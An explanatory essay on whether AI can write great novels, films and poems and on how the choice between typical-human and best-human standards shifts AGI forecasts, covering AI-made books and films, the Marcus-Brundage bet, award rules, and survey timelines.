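Writing may also become less varied when people use AI. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) describes sameness within one model's output, across different models, and in texts people write with AI help. *Narrative Flattening* cites a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser in which AI assistance improved individual stories but made them more alike.

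Similarity between AI-written stories is a bigger problem under the best-human standard than under the typical-human one. The typical-human standard requires only everyday creativity, so a decent story can meet it even if it resembles others. A novel that resembled thousands of others would fail the best-human standard, however well written each page was.

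## Whole novels and films, and who decides that they are great

By late 2026 AI systems had written complete novels and generated every image in several feature films. But people did much of the work on most of these, so what each one shows about AI depends on which parts the AI did. Blind tests of AI prose have mostly used passages of a few hundred words. The evidence about whole works is much less systematic, because most of it comes from makers' accounts, press reports and box-office figures.

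### Novels

The most automated example is *Precinct 99*, a series of three detective novels. In AI Central's *I Let AI Write Three Complete Novels While I Slept* (2026), a blogger explains how a program produced them over a weekend. It worked through each book one chapter at a time:

1. It took the next chapter from an outline and read the last 2,000 words of the story so far.
2. It wrote a detailed brief for the chapter, and then a draft.
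3. It criticised the draft, rewrote it and added the result to the book.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the drafts for about $20 a book, using an outline and character sheets by xAI's model Grok. The blogger claims to have supplied only the genre. This slightly understates the human contribution, because the blogger also asked Grok for stock elements of buddy-cop stories and had to step in when points of view got mixed up in the early chapters. The books are good evidence that a novel-length story now needs very little human work. They are a poor guide to how good such a story can be, because the blogger requested typical AI phrasing to preserve a record of how AI fiction read in early 2026.

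The journalist David Corn (2026), in *I asked AI to write a novel. It's not so bad*, gave Claude one paragraph of plot about a failed novelist who secretly publishes a chatbot's book as his own. In a few minutes Claude wrote a novel in fifteen chapters and added a daughter to the story. Corn thought it "isn't so bad". He wanted to know whether AI could write books that some readers would accept or even pay for, and he pointed out that most human stories aren't masterpieces either. His verdict is one professional's opinion, and he knew that Claude had written the book.

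A novel that experts admired without knowing that AI had written it would be stronger evidence. Two disputed novels can't count as examples, because nobody has shown publicly that AI wrote them. Jerry Falade's first crime novel reportedly sold for $2 million after a 14-way auction, but his own agents then withdrew it over suspected AI use, according to Schmidt, Michel and Brammer, in *An author's $2 million book deal was pulled over suspected AI use*. The agents told publishers that the manuscript had "dazzled" them, but that they could no longer establish how it was written. Falade denies using AI and has posted messages about the book from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. He also said that three Black authors had lost deals or seen them disrupted after similar suspicions in the year his deal was pulled. Mia Ballard's *Shy Girl* also lost its publisher after such allegations, which she denies,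 according to The Week's *When bots write books* (2026).

### Feature films

Film-makers usually use "fully AI" to mean that AI made all the pictures. The table compares four films. The details of *Brainstare* come from *AI-Generated Feature Films Have Arrived* (2026), a press release by its makers, Dikenga Films. Those of *Hell Grind* come from Fortress of Solitude's *The World's First AI Feature Film Was Made In 14 Days*. The main source for *Sanxingdui: Future Past* is unwire.hk's *中國首部全 AI 電影票房失利 千萬元製作上映 3 星期僅收 180 萬元* (2026). The sources for *Gods Don't Give Gifts* are CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* and ČT24's *První celovečerní AI film v amerických kinech*.

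| Film | What people did | What AI made | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Brainstare* | Script and direction | Images, performances, voices, music and sound design | Feature length |
| *Hell Grind* | Script and direction | Characters, settings and props | 95 minutes; 15 people; 14 days; $500,000 |
| *Sanxingdui: Future Past* | Direction, editing, story decisions and work in many other film crafts | Images, some sound effects and perhaps much of the script | 100 minutes; nearly 100 people; two years; more than $1.5 million |
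| *Gods Don't Give Gifts* | Script, direction, voices, editing and music | Images | About 31 people; one year |

*Sanxingdui*, a Chinese science-fiction film about a world ruled by algorithms, is the best-documented example. *China's first fully AI-generated feature film to hit cinemas on Friday* (Chen, 2026) reports that the filmmakers generated more than 1.2 million preliminary images and over 100 versions of the whole film. An executive at the studio, Bona Film Group, said that AI had saved money on actors and large scenes but hadn't necessarily reduced the staff or time needed.

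Reports differ about who wrote the script. Bona said people led the concept, art direction and story decisions, according to El Litoral's *China exhibe en cines primer largometraje generado íntegramente con IA*. But according to the Greek news site Enikos, the Guardian reported that Bona had used its own AI tool, Bowen, for the script. Both accounts may be true if people chose and revised the tool's output.

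The film opened on 23 October 2026 and earned about 1.8 million yuan in three weeks, less than a fifth of its cost. In the first six days, its screenings averaged no more than two people, according to Xataka's *La primera película hecha con IA no participará en los Oscar*. Viewers complained of stiff faces, disconnected shots and a fragmentary story. A commentator in the People's Daily blamed the team's method of generating masses of pictures first and then building parts of the story around them.

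The acting also failed in small ways. A critical essay from the Shanghai news site Wenhui describes a scene in which a king threatens a woman with a dagger. She is supposed to be terrified, but her breathing stays even. Fortress of Solitude's reviewer thinks that makers of AI films favour demons and explosions because these hide faults that a quiet conversation would expose. *Sanxingdui* supports this view, although some people judged the film less harshly. One viewer wrote online that they often forgot AI had made it, and the Guardian's reporter thought it was perhaps only a little worse than many conventional action films.

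Critics have disliked other AI films too. Fortress of Solitude's reviewer called *Hell Grind* "cold, lifeless, boring, unoriginal, and cheap", though most of the review concerns the trailer. A PetaPixel critic found a 75-minute AI docudrama at the Tribeca festival wooden and emotionally empty, according to Monitor.hr's *Kad AI glumi da snima film*. When *Gods Don't Give Gifts* began a limited American release on 4 December, its trailer had more than 2.5 million views, though views mostly measure curiosity.

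### Whether a long AI story holds together

Language models used to be bad at keeping a long story consistent. *Style over Story* (2025) cites studies from 2022 to 2025 in which models lost track of long plots, wrote weak characters, struggled with suspense and missed the requested length.

One remedy is to have the model write a chapter at a time, as the program behind *Precinct 99* does. The program's maker estimated that most models can write 2,000 to 3,000 words before the story starts to lose coherence. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) used the same remedy for four-chapter stories, because longer stories were still difficult for many models. The stories averaged 6,500 to 9,400 words, depending on the model.

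In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words and compared two methods of keeping them consistent. With their own method, which tracks the state of the story, neither consistency nor writing quality fell noticeably as the stories approached the length of a full novel. The other method did worse as the stories grew longer. These are benchmark scores, and a consistent story can still be dull, but the results suggest that inconsistency may not hold AI novels back for long.

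For *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), human readers also read and rated ten whole books by ten AI models, from a collection averaging 49,000 words per book. Scores exceeded 4 out of 5 for relevance, coherence, fluency and diversity. The readers also rated engagement, which the paper does not include among the strong results. Agreement between readers was only 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper attributes this partly to taste and partly to the difficulty of following such long texts.

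Reading whole books takes so long that researchers would like AI models to judge them. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, describes an analysis of 1,056 stories in which AI and human ratings ranked story-writing systems in much the same order. Their agreement on individual stories was only moderate to weak, which seriously limits the use of AI ratings for identifying a great novel.

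*What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025) trained a model to judge novels using 176,000 reader reviews of 450 books, and tested it on another 150 books. The model agreed with people better than GPT-4o did, according to the survey. But it receives only a summary of each book, so it can learn which plots readers like without seeing the prose.

Professional writers tend to criticize AI drafts for faults other than inconsistency. *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026) lists complaints that earlier researchers collected from writers, who found the drafts repetitive and full of clichés, with little subtext and predictable, preachy endings. The researchers developed Fabula, a Google DeepMind writing program, with the help of 42 writing experts. It tries to avoid these faults by planning the story before writing it, including listing well-known stories to avoid and deciding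 what each character is hiding. Its more advanced versions also write several drafts of a scene and have an AI critic choose the best, which improved the stories by the researchers' own measures. In the design sessions, published writers asked for help with stories they had already begun, rather than for a program to invent one.

### How much of the work people did

An editor who picked out one great book from 1,000 written by a model would make a large and skilled contribution. A 100,000-word novel takes almost seven hours to read at 250 words a minute, so reading all 1,000 would take about 6,700 hours, or more than three years of full-time work.

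The system could also choose for itself, as Fabula's AI critic does. The choice then counts as part of the system's work, as long as it submits one novel and nobody searches the other 999 for a better one.

Selection can matter even more in a film, because people choose again for every shot. If *Sanxingdui* has 1,500 shots (a figure invented for illustration), its makers generated 800 preliminary images for each. A viewer who admires one of these shots is admiring the makers' choice as well as the model's image.

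Supplying the plot is a smaller contribution than it may seem. Shakespeare took most of his plots from earlier books, and we still credit him with the plays. Corn's paragraph set out the main events of his novel and left Claude to invent the scenes, the minor characters and all the dialogue. A person who outlined every chapter would do much more of the work, as would one who wrote detailed summaries like those the researchers gave the fine-tuned model when it competed with trained writers.

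Human novelists also get help from publishers, who commission books on subjects they have chosen, and from editors, who ask for cuts and new endings. It would be fair to give an AI system the same help, provided that the editor comments but doesn't write any of the book. For a film, supporters of the best-human standard need to say which jobs the system must do. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* could show that AI equals the best animators, but any praise from critics for its dialogue would belong to the people who wrote and spoke it.

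### A median Neruda poem and the best one

On 17 October 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, how well a future model would write poetry (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025). Cowen guessed that within a year an OpenAI model would be able to write a poem as good as the median poem by Pablo Neruda, the Chilean Nobel laureate. But he saw a big gap between a Neruda poem that rates 7 out of 10 and one that rates 10. He expected AI to reach 8.8 within a few years and doubted that it would ever reach 10. Altman answered, "I think we will reach the 10, and you won't care."

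Neruda's median poem is probably better than anything most published poets write, let alone the average adult, so the two men disagreed only about the very top of the range. Under the typical-human standard, their disagreement wouldn't matter. According to an essayist for Wisdom of Crowds, Cowen said on another occasion that AI had already equalled the median Neruda poem. The essayist grants that ChatGPT can imitate Neruda well enough to fool readers who aren't experts on him. Even a perfect imitation would depend heavily on Neruda, who had to develop the style.

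Cowen's doubt comes from the way companies evaluate and train their models. Graders often use a rubric, a list of qualities with points for each, and developers can train a model to score well on it. Cowen thought this would produce very good poems, but that a 10 might have a quality the rubric left out, so more training on rubrics could be counterproductive. For instance, Walt Whitman's poems would have lost points under a rubric that rewarded rhyme and regular metre. Cowen also worried that the graders would be living poets who could not write a 10 themselves.

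Altman replied that people who can't write a 10 may still be able to recognise one. This seems right, since many good critics write no poetry. Cowen then suggested that perhaps only humanity as a whole decides what is a 10, by a slow and slightly mysterious process. Altman accepted that the verdict might change between generations, but thought an AI could still learn from it. Models can learn from past verdicts on poems, but a verdict on a new kind of poem may arrive decades too late to help train the model that wrote it.

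### The possible judges

In *How long until AI writes a great poem?*, an essay in the literary newsletter The Common Reader, a critic replied to the exchange by describing three ways we decide that art is excellent. Later artists learn from it and build on it, scholars and critics compare it with other works, and ordinary readers judge it for themselves. The critic objected that Altman's method uses only the last two. Prizes and sales are two other possible measures.

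| Judge | What this judge can miss | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Blind readers | Influence on later writers, and qualities that appear only on rereading | Weeks |
| Critics | What ordinary readers enjoy; critics also usually know who made the work | Weeks to years |
| Prize juries | Works that nobody enters or that the rules exclude | About a year |
| Sales | Quality that few buyers want | Weeks to months |
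| Lasting reputation | Good works that people forgot by accident, and anything recent | Decades |

Sales are probably the worst guide to greatness. In August 2026 a mother and son in China released *Niu Lai*, an animated film they had made over about five years. Viewers mocked its crude pictures and stiff movements, clips spread online, and the film took more than 51 million yuan in three weeks. That was about 28 times what *Sanxingdui* took in the same length of time, but it doesn't mean *Niu Lai* was 28 times as good. According to unwire.hk, curiosity helped sell the film, so the two results don't show that audiences reject AI either.

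Book sales depend partly on how shops recommend books. The romance novelist Coral Hart told the Guardian that Amazon's algorithm for Kindle books favours writers who publish at least once a month, according to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026). A program that can write a novel overnight would do well under such a system even if its books were mediocre.

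Lasting reputation is the most convincing evidence of greatness, but it comes too late for most purposes. *Moby-Dick* appeared in 1851, and readers neglected it until the 1920s. If AGI required a novel with an established reputation, a system could write a great one and nobody would know for seventy years. Recognition can come sooner, and *The Common Reader* cites Wordsworth as a poet who was known to be great in his lifetime.

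A blind panel of critics reading whole books would be a reasonable compromise. Suppose twenty critics each read the same ten new novels, five by a single AI system and five by leading novelists, without knowing which were which. Reading five books by the system would also let them notice if its stories were too much alike. The reading would take about 1,300 hours in total, or eight months of one person's working time, so the test would be expensive but possible. It would not measure a book's influence on later writers, but a system that did well could at least claim to equal good contemporary novelists. The organisers could also ask new critics to read the books ten years later.

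### Award rules that exclude AI work

The rules of major prizes may prevent an AI work from winning, however good it is. This limits their use in defining the best human level, even though they leave the judging to somebody else. According to Xataka, the 2027 Oscars will limit acting awards to roles that people demonstrably performed, with their consent, and will require scripts to have human authors. The Academy may also ask film-makers how they used AI.

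The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' rules for animated features don't mention AI. They define animation as giving characters or objects the illusion of life through movement created by human means, and require it in at least 75% of a film that runs longer than 40 minutes. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* is not among the 38 eligible animated films listed in the Academy's *99th Academy Awards* (2026). According to ČT24, a committee of the Academy's animation branch decided that the film did not meet the definition.

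The makers plan to appeal and will cite *Apollo 10½*, a 2022 film that the Academy first rejected and then readmitted. The comparison is weak, because people animated that film by drawing over footage of live actors, while a model produced the movement in *Gods Don't Give Gifts*. The makers have also entered their film for other awards, including directing and adapted screenplay. Winning the screenplay award would not be evidence about AI, because people wrote the screenplay.

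Prizes may reasonably honour human craft and so exclude AI work, whatever its quality. Chess tournaments exclude computers for a similar reason, and this isn't evidence that computers play badly. Winning a major prize for a novel or film is therefore a poor condition for AGI. The same problem affects bets that mention the Pulitzer Prize or the Oscars, such as the one between Marcus and Brundage. A better condition would be that an independent jury rates the work as highly as recent winners, ignoring the rules about who made it.

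Organisers who exclude AI must also decide whether an author has used it, and suspicion alone may damage a book. Thélyson Orélien's novel *C'était ça ou mourir* fell out of contention for France's Prix Goncourt in October 2026, amid allegations that AI had written it and separate claims of plagiarism. Orélien later stopped gathering evidence that he hadn't used AI, according to *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026) by Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing software. His decision doesn't confirm that he used AI, because a writer who works alone may have little evidence that he didn't.

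### Telling readers that AI wrote it

When Altman said "you won't care", he meant that people value great art partly because a person made it. He compared poetry with chess, in which computers are far better than people but players still care about beating a human opponent. According to The Decoder, he has also predicted that human-made work will become much more valuable as AI text and pictures become common. Cowen promised that he would care about a perfect AI poem. In the talk that the Wisdom of Crowds essayist describes, he expected a new generation to grow up without sentimental attachment to the real Neruda.

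If Altman is right, AI could meet the best-human standard without anyone taking much pleasure in its work, just as chess programs surpassed the champions without replacing them. The comparison is imperfect because a chess program proves its strength by winning games, while a poem has no such test and its quality depends partly on how readers respond. If readers stop caring as soon as they learn that an AI wrote it, someone has to decide whether that response should count.

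Researchers can measure the effect of an AI label by giving two groups the same poem or picture and telling only one of them that AI made it. These experiments have usually found that the label lowers ratings. The cause may be prejudice against machines, or that we admire people for doing difficult things and don't feel the same about a program.

Something similar happened outside the laboratory with Falade's novel. Publishers had competed to buy the same manuscript that his agents later withdrew. Doubts about its origin had made it unsellable, although the text had not changed. Publishers had practical reasons to worry, including copyright, their reputation and whether they could trust the author, but these were unrelated to how well the book was written.

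Knowing about the author sometimes does change what a work means. A memoir of a prison camp is worth much less if its author never went there, because readers relied on it as testimony. The Wisdom of Crowds essayist thinks that poetry is partly like this, and that Neruda's lines move us because they come from a real man's experience of love and death. This seems true of some poems but less true of most novels and films, whose audiences know that the events are invented and often know almost nothing about the people who made them.

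A reader choosing a book may care a great deal about who wrote it, and publishers should tell them. In a test of the best-human standard, though, the organisers should hide which works are by AI until the judges have given their verdicts.

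## How the choice of standard moves forecasts

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage have a bet that depends partly on ordinary abilities and partly on work of the highest human quality. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (30 December 2024), they listed ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to one of Marcus's choice.

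They describe four of the tasks as ones that people might expect of ordinary adults, two as requiring expert ability, and four as pushing the limits of the most proficient people. The order of their list suggests this division:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and answer questions about it |
| | Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text |
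| | Write short biographies and obituaries as good as those in the New York Times, without invented facts |
| | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases |
| | Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction |
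| | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays |
| | Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries |
| | Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that a computer can check |

The classification is rough. Few ordinary adults could write a New York Times obituary, and a participant in *On Progress Toward AGI* asked how much education these adults were supposed to have.

The tasks come from two earlier lists by Marcus. One was for AGI itself. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) describe an early version of it, which included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing long programs without bugs and formalising proofs. Marcus had offered Elon Musk a bet on that version, and supporters raised the pool to $500,000, but Musk didn't respond. The other list was for intelligence that matches leading humans, and it seems to come from Marcus's essay *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*. If so, he first proposed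 the prize-calibre tasks as a test of something above AGI. Some readers of Marcus and Brundage objected that the tasks set the bar too high for AGI, and one said that success at any of the three would show substantially more than AGI requires.

### What Brundage needs to win

If AI manages all six tasks for ordinary adults and experts, Brundage still needs two of the last four to win. Formalising proofs looks the easiest of these, because a computer can check the result. He would also need a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery. If AI produces none of these, it can complete at most seven tasks and Brundage loses.

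He could still win without AI writing a great literary work if it made a Nobel-calibre discovery and managed the other seven tasks. The bet therefore applies the best-human standard to at least one field, which need not be an art.

The odds suggest that Brundage was very confident. If his probability of winning is p, he breaks even when 2,000p = 20,000(1 − p), so p is 10/11, or about 91%. But both men pledged to donate their full stakes whoever wins, so if Brundage loses, he gives up control of $20,000 that he was going to donate anyway. People may accept worse odds when that is all they risk, so he may have been somewhat less than 91% sure.

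Several of the conditions make the tasks easier or harder than they look:

- Ten completely separate systems would not count, but developers may tailor a system to a task to some degree.
- A task counts if it is technically feasible at a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried it.
- The books, screenplays and discoveries must involve little or no human help.
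- After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage limited the proofs to those that rely on existing libraries of formal mathematics or a little further reading. A system has to formalise 20 papers out of 20.

The limit on effort largely prevents a team from finding a great novel by reading masses of drafts. At $20 a draft, which is about what each *Precinct 99* novel cost, $1 million would pay for 50,000 drafts. Ten person-weeks is about 400 hours, enough to read 60 of them, so the system would have to do nearly all the choosing itself.

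The rule of 20 out of 20 is also strict, because a system that succeeded on 95% of such papers would have a 36% chance of succeeding on all 20.

One reader of the bet pointed out that it doesn't say how often a system must repeat its success. The bet explicitly requires reliability for answering questions about novels and for writing code, but not for writing legal briefs, where a single good one might be luck. A panel of judges, chosen by mutual agreement, has broad discretion over such issues.

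Another reader proposed mixing AI books and screenplays with award-winning human ones that the judges hadn't read, and asking which were by AI. The AI would pass if the judges placed its work with the winners. This would test whether the AI's work could pass as human more than whether it was good, since judges might recognise a model's style in a book they thought was superb. Asking them which works deserved a prize would be better.

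### The state of the tasks and the odds

In September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He has money and his reputation at stake, and his statement isn't a ruling by the judges. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the video-game task may be close, though commercial games are longer and messier. Astra has also helped formalise a difficult mathematical proof. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers that tried the model before its release, called it a fully capable AI engineer, but that doesn't show it can reliably write 10,000 lines without a bug.

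The prize-calibre tasks look harder. Blind comparisons have shown that models can write a good page of prose, but nobody has shown that they can write a whole Pulitzer-calibre book. Some evidence for shorter fiction is disputed. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Fall of Award-Winning Literature* reports that the 2026 winners of the Caine Prize for African Writing and the Commonwealth Short Story Prize were both suspected of AI use. The AI-text detector Pangram classified both stories as AI-generated, although it had rated all 25 earlier Caine winners as human. The Caine organisers opened an investigation, and the author's agency maintains that the work is his own.

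A detector can't prove who wrote a story. Even if a model did write both winning stories, the prizes would be weak evidence that AI could do the Pulitzer task, which requires books. The Algorithmic Bridge calls the Caine winner poor and concludes that AI could win prizes without first becoming a great writer. Someone who trusts the juries more could take the same awards as a sign of quality.

From 2027, the Pulitzer Prizes will require entrants in the book categories to disclose AI use, according to The Decoder's *This year's Pulitzer Prizes saw a record number of winners*. Marcus and Brundage ask only for work of Pulitzer calibre, so their judges can ignore the prize's rules.

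The available odds and Marcus's own forecast both came long before Astra. In January 2025, 54 people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, in *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. At those odds, Brundage should expect to lose about $16,000. Marcus also predicted in 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year, according to *2025 in AI predictions*.

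Forecasters on the same Metaculus page gave a 96% chance that more than two of the achievements Marcus had proposed would happen before 2030. They gave 99% for reading a novel and reliably answering questions about it, and 90% for formalising arbitrary proofs. They were optimistic about many of Marcus's tasks but still thought Brundage would lose. The prize-calibre tasks explain only part of the gap between 96% and 17%, because the 96% forecast also required at least three successes rather than eight and allowed two more years.

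### What some well-known forecasts require

Published dates for AGI run from 2027 into the next century. The Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) is about how anyone could grade such predictions. It begins with the *State of AI Report 2026* by the investor Nathan Benaich. The report's last prediction is "AGI 2027", with no definition. Benaich grades his predictions each year, and he counts one with several conditions as fully correct only if it meets all of them. Of the previous ten, he scored two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. He can't grade "AGI 2027" this way because it has no conditions.

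Other forecasts are more specific. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, predicts when AI will be able to replace human coders at an AI company. Metaculus has separate questions about "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system", and lists the tests that a system must pass for each.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asking separately about particular tasks, all tasks and all occupations. In *When Machines Overtake Us*, Hans (2017) describes the paper on the first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, led by Katja Grace. The 2023 figures are from its successor, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

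| Forecast | What has to happen | Date | When people answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report 2026* | No definition | 2027 | October 2026 |
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo) | AI can do an AI company's coding in place of people | 2028 | April 2026 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a Turing test, a common-sense language test and a school mathematics exam, and learns the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* | August 2028 | July 2026 |
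| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, a broad knowledge exam and a programming test, and assembles a complicated model car | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | April and May 2026 |
| AI Impacts, all tasks | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 | 2023 |
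| AI Impacts, all occupations | Machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 | 2023 |
| AI Impacts, bestselling fiction | AI writes a novel or story good enough for the New York Times bestseller list | 2049 | 2016 |

All the dates except the *State of AI Report*'s are medians or central estimates. The Metaculus dates come from its July 2026 list of questions on AGI.

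Neither Metaculus question tests creative writing, so the four years between the two dates don't measure the time from ordinary to excellent creative work. They probably reflect the difficulty of robotics and of the longer Turing test. A system could pass all the tests for "first general AI system" without ever having written a good story, but it would need a robot body to assemble the model car. Metaculus also asks when a system will pass particular tests, so the answer depends partly on whether anyone runs them.

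The Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers creative work, because novelists and screenwriters have mainly non-physical occupations. At the 90th percentile, AI would have to write better than nine out of ten professional novelists, but wouldn't have to equal the best. Lee summarises the definition differently, as exceeding the top tenth of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. An AI that wrote poor novels could still be AGI if 90% of the work is enough, but not if it must succeed in every occupation.

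The cost limit may also exclude some systems that have the required ability. A model that wrote superb novels for ten times what a publisher pays a novelist would meet the best-human standard for fiction but fail this test.

Different forecasts use different names for the same level of ability. *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI*, a running estimate of progress, defines AGI as a machine that performs at the level of a median human, including in the physical world. It uses "artificial superintelligence" for a machine at the level of an expert in practically any field. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel would use "AGI" for something very close to that expert level. The countdown could therefore reach 100% decades before the panel's date without either being wrong.

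### Differences that have nothing to do with the definition

The Metaculus forecasters expect general AI in 2032, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect AGI in 2050. The 18-year gap can't be attributed to the panel's tougher definition alone, because the two groups contain different people, who answered different kinds of question a few months apart. The panel's date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median probability of 80% that most panelists will agree before then that AGI exists.

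A median date that assumes AGI will arrive before 2100 would be later without that assumption. If someone gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, their conditional median is the year by which 50% of the conditional probability has accumulated. Their overall median is the year by which 62.5% has accumulated, because 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. This calculation applies to one consistent forecaster, and the medians of a panel don't necessarily follow it.

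Some comparisons change fewer things at once.

| What differs | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | Forecasting Research Institute: superforecasters (2047) and experts (2050), same definition | 3 years |
| Survey date | AI Impacts, all tasks: 2022 survey (2060) and 2023 survey (2047), same definition | 13 years |
| Tests | Metaculus: "weakly general AI" (2028) and "first general AI system" (2032), same site | 4 years |
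| Wording | AI Impacts, 2023: all tasks (2047) and all occupations (2116), same survey | 69 years |

The two dates in the last row should be close together. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines did every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every job. AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers to one question or the other, so a difference between the groups is unlikely to explain the gap. The researchers seem to have thought about jobs and tasks in different ways, perhaps imagining a real workplace when asked about jobs and a list of technical problems when asked about tasks. The gap therefore doesn't prove that definitions matter more than anything else.

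A difference in wording can therefore move a forecast by decades even if it barely changes what AI must be able to do. Every other comparison in the table calls for caution too, because when forecasters give a later date for a more demanding standard, some of the delay may come from what the wording brings to mind.

Surveys sometimes use the same term for different standards. AI Impacts calls its all-tasks milestone "high-level machine intelligence", a phrase other surveys have used for carrying out most human professions as well as a typical person. A reader who plotted dates from both kinds of survey on one chart could mistake a change of threshold for a change of opinion.

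Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to write bestselling fiction by 2049, 12 years before they expected it to do every task better than people. They also expected it to write good high-school essays by 2026. That forecast was probably too cautious, since in 2023 GPT-4 scored 4 out of 6, about the average, on the essays in the GRE, the American test for graduate admissions. The date for bestselling fiction may also be too late, though one early success is limited evidence, and a bestselling novel needn't be a great one.

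The same forecaster can reach a different verdict on the same date if the standard for AGI changes. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* describes an interview in which Jensen Huang said that AGI had already been achieved. His example was an AI agent that makes an app briefly worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. If that had been the threshold, the same view of AI would have required him to say that AGI was nowhere near.

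Greg Brockman's position is harder to interpret. Earlier in 2026 he said he was "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that by September he thought OpenAI had reached it, though he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. OpenAI's models had improved in the meantime, so he may have changed his mind for good reasons. But without a fixed threshold, nobody else can tell how much of the change came from the models and how much from his standard.

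### How long AI takes to go from average to best

The choice between the typical-human and best-human standards matters most when AI spends a long time between the two levels. AI Impacts has collected case studies of how long this took for particular skills. AI Impacts (2020) found that one skill, the video game *StarCraft*, took about twenty years from beginner to high professional level. Three others show how widely the times vary:

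| Skill | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Beginner, by 1987 | Best human, 2017 | More than 30 |
| Image recognition | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

The chess figure comes from Elo ratings, which are calculated from the results of games. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a 1957 program had a rating of around 800, a beginner's level, though the source for this rating is not very reliable. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, above Kasparov's 2851. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but one match didn't prove that it was the stronger player overall.

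The average rated player is better than a beginner, with a rating of about 1500. If progress had been steady, at about 43 points a year, programs would have reached that level around 1973 and taken another 33 years to pass the best human. But only people who play fairly seriously have ratings, and many adults can't play at all, so the full 49 years may be closer to the truth for a comparison with the median adult.

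In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) could establish only that programs had passed beginners by 1987, because early programs seldom played in tournaments. It is clearer when programs passed the best players. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in May 2017, and a version announced that October won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten him.

The figure for image recognition rests on a much smaller comparison with people. In the test, a program or person sees a picture and gets five guesses at its category. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people, made up of researchers and a few friends, took the test, and their median score was 81%. A program got about 85% in 2012, and another exceeded 95% in 2015, slightly above the higher-scoring of two trained annotators. Nobody makes a career of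 this task, so the best possible human performance might be higher. The three years are the time AI took to get from the level of untrained people to that of someone who had practised.

This lack of human data is a general problem. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project that tried to measure how long AI takes to go from average to superhuman skill, found that for some tasks researchers had tested programs only against experts. In fiction, the most careful comparison of AI and human prose used trained writers, and hardly anyone has measured how well a median adult would do.

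Recent results in technical subjects suggest faster progress. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab put people and AI models on one scale, using their scores on technical and scientific benchmarks. The average human scores 0.55 on this scale and a top performer 4.53, with an expert halfway between them at 2.54. Leading models passed the average human in late 2022 and the expert in 2025. The Lab expected them to reach the top performer in October 2027 (range May 2027 to March 2028), about five years after they passed the average human.

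The Lab's estimate has serious limits. Most groups of people have only two to four data points, and those for top performers include one champion at a geography game and one mathematician who had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Lab also left out 8 of 38 benchmarks because they are easy for people and hard for AI models. With all 38 included, the average human ranked above the experts, mainly because average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, while experts had taken difficult scientific ones. A reader objected that AI can't have passed the average human in 2022, since average humans still have jobs. The Lab replied that its results apply only to well-defined technical problems.

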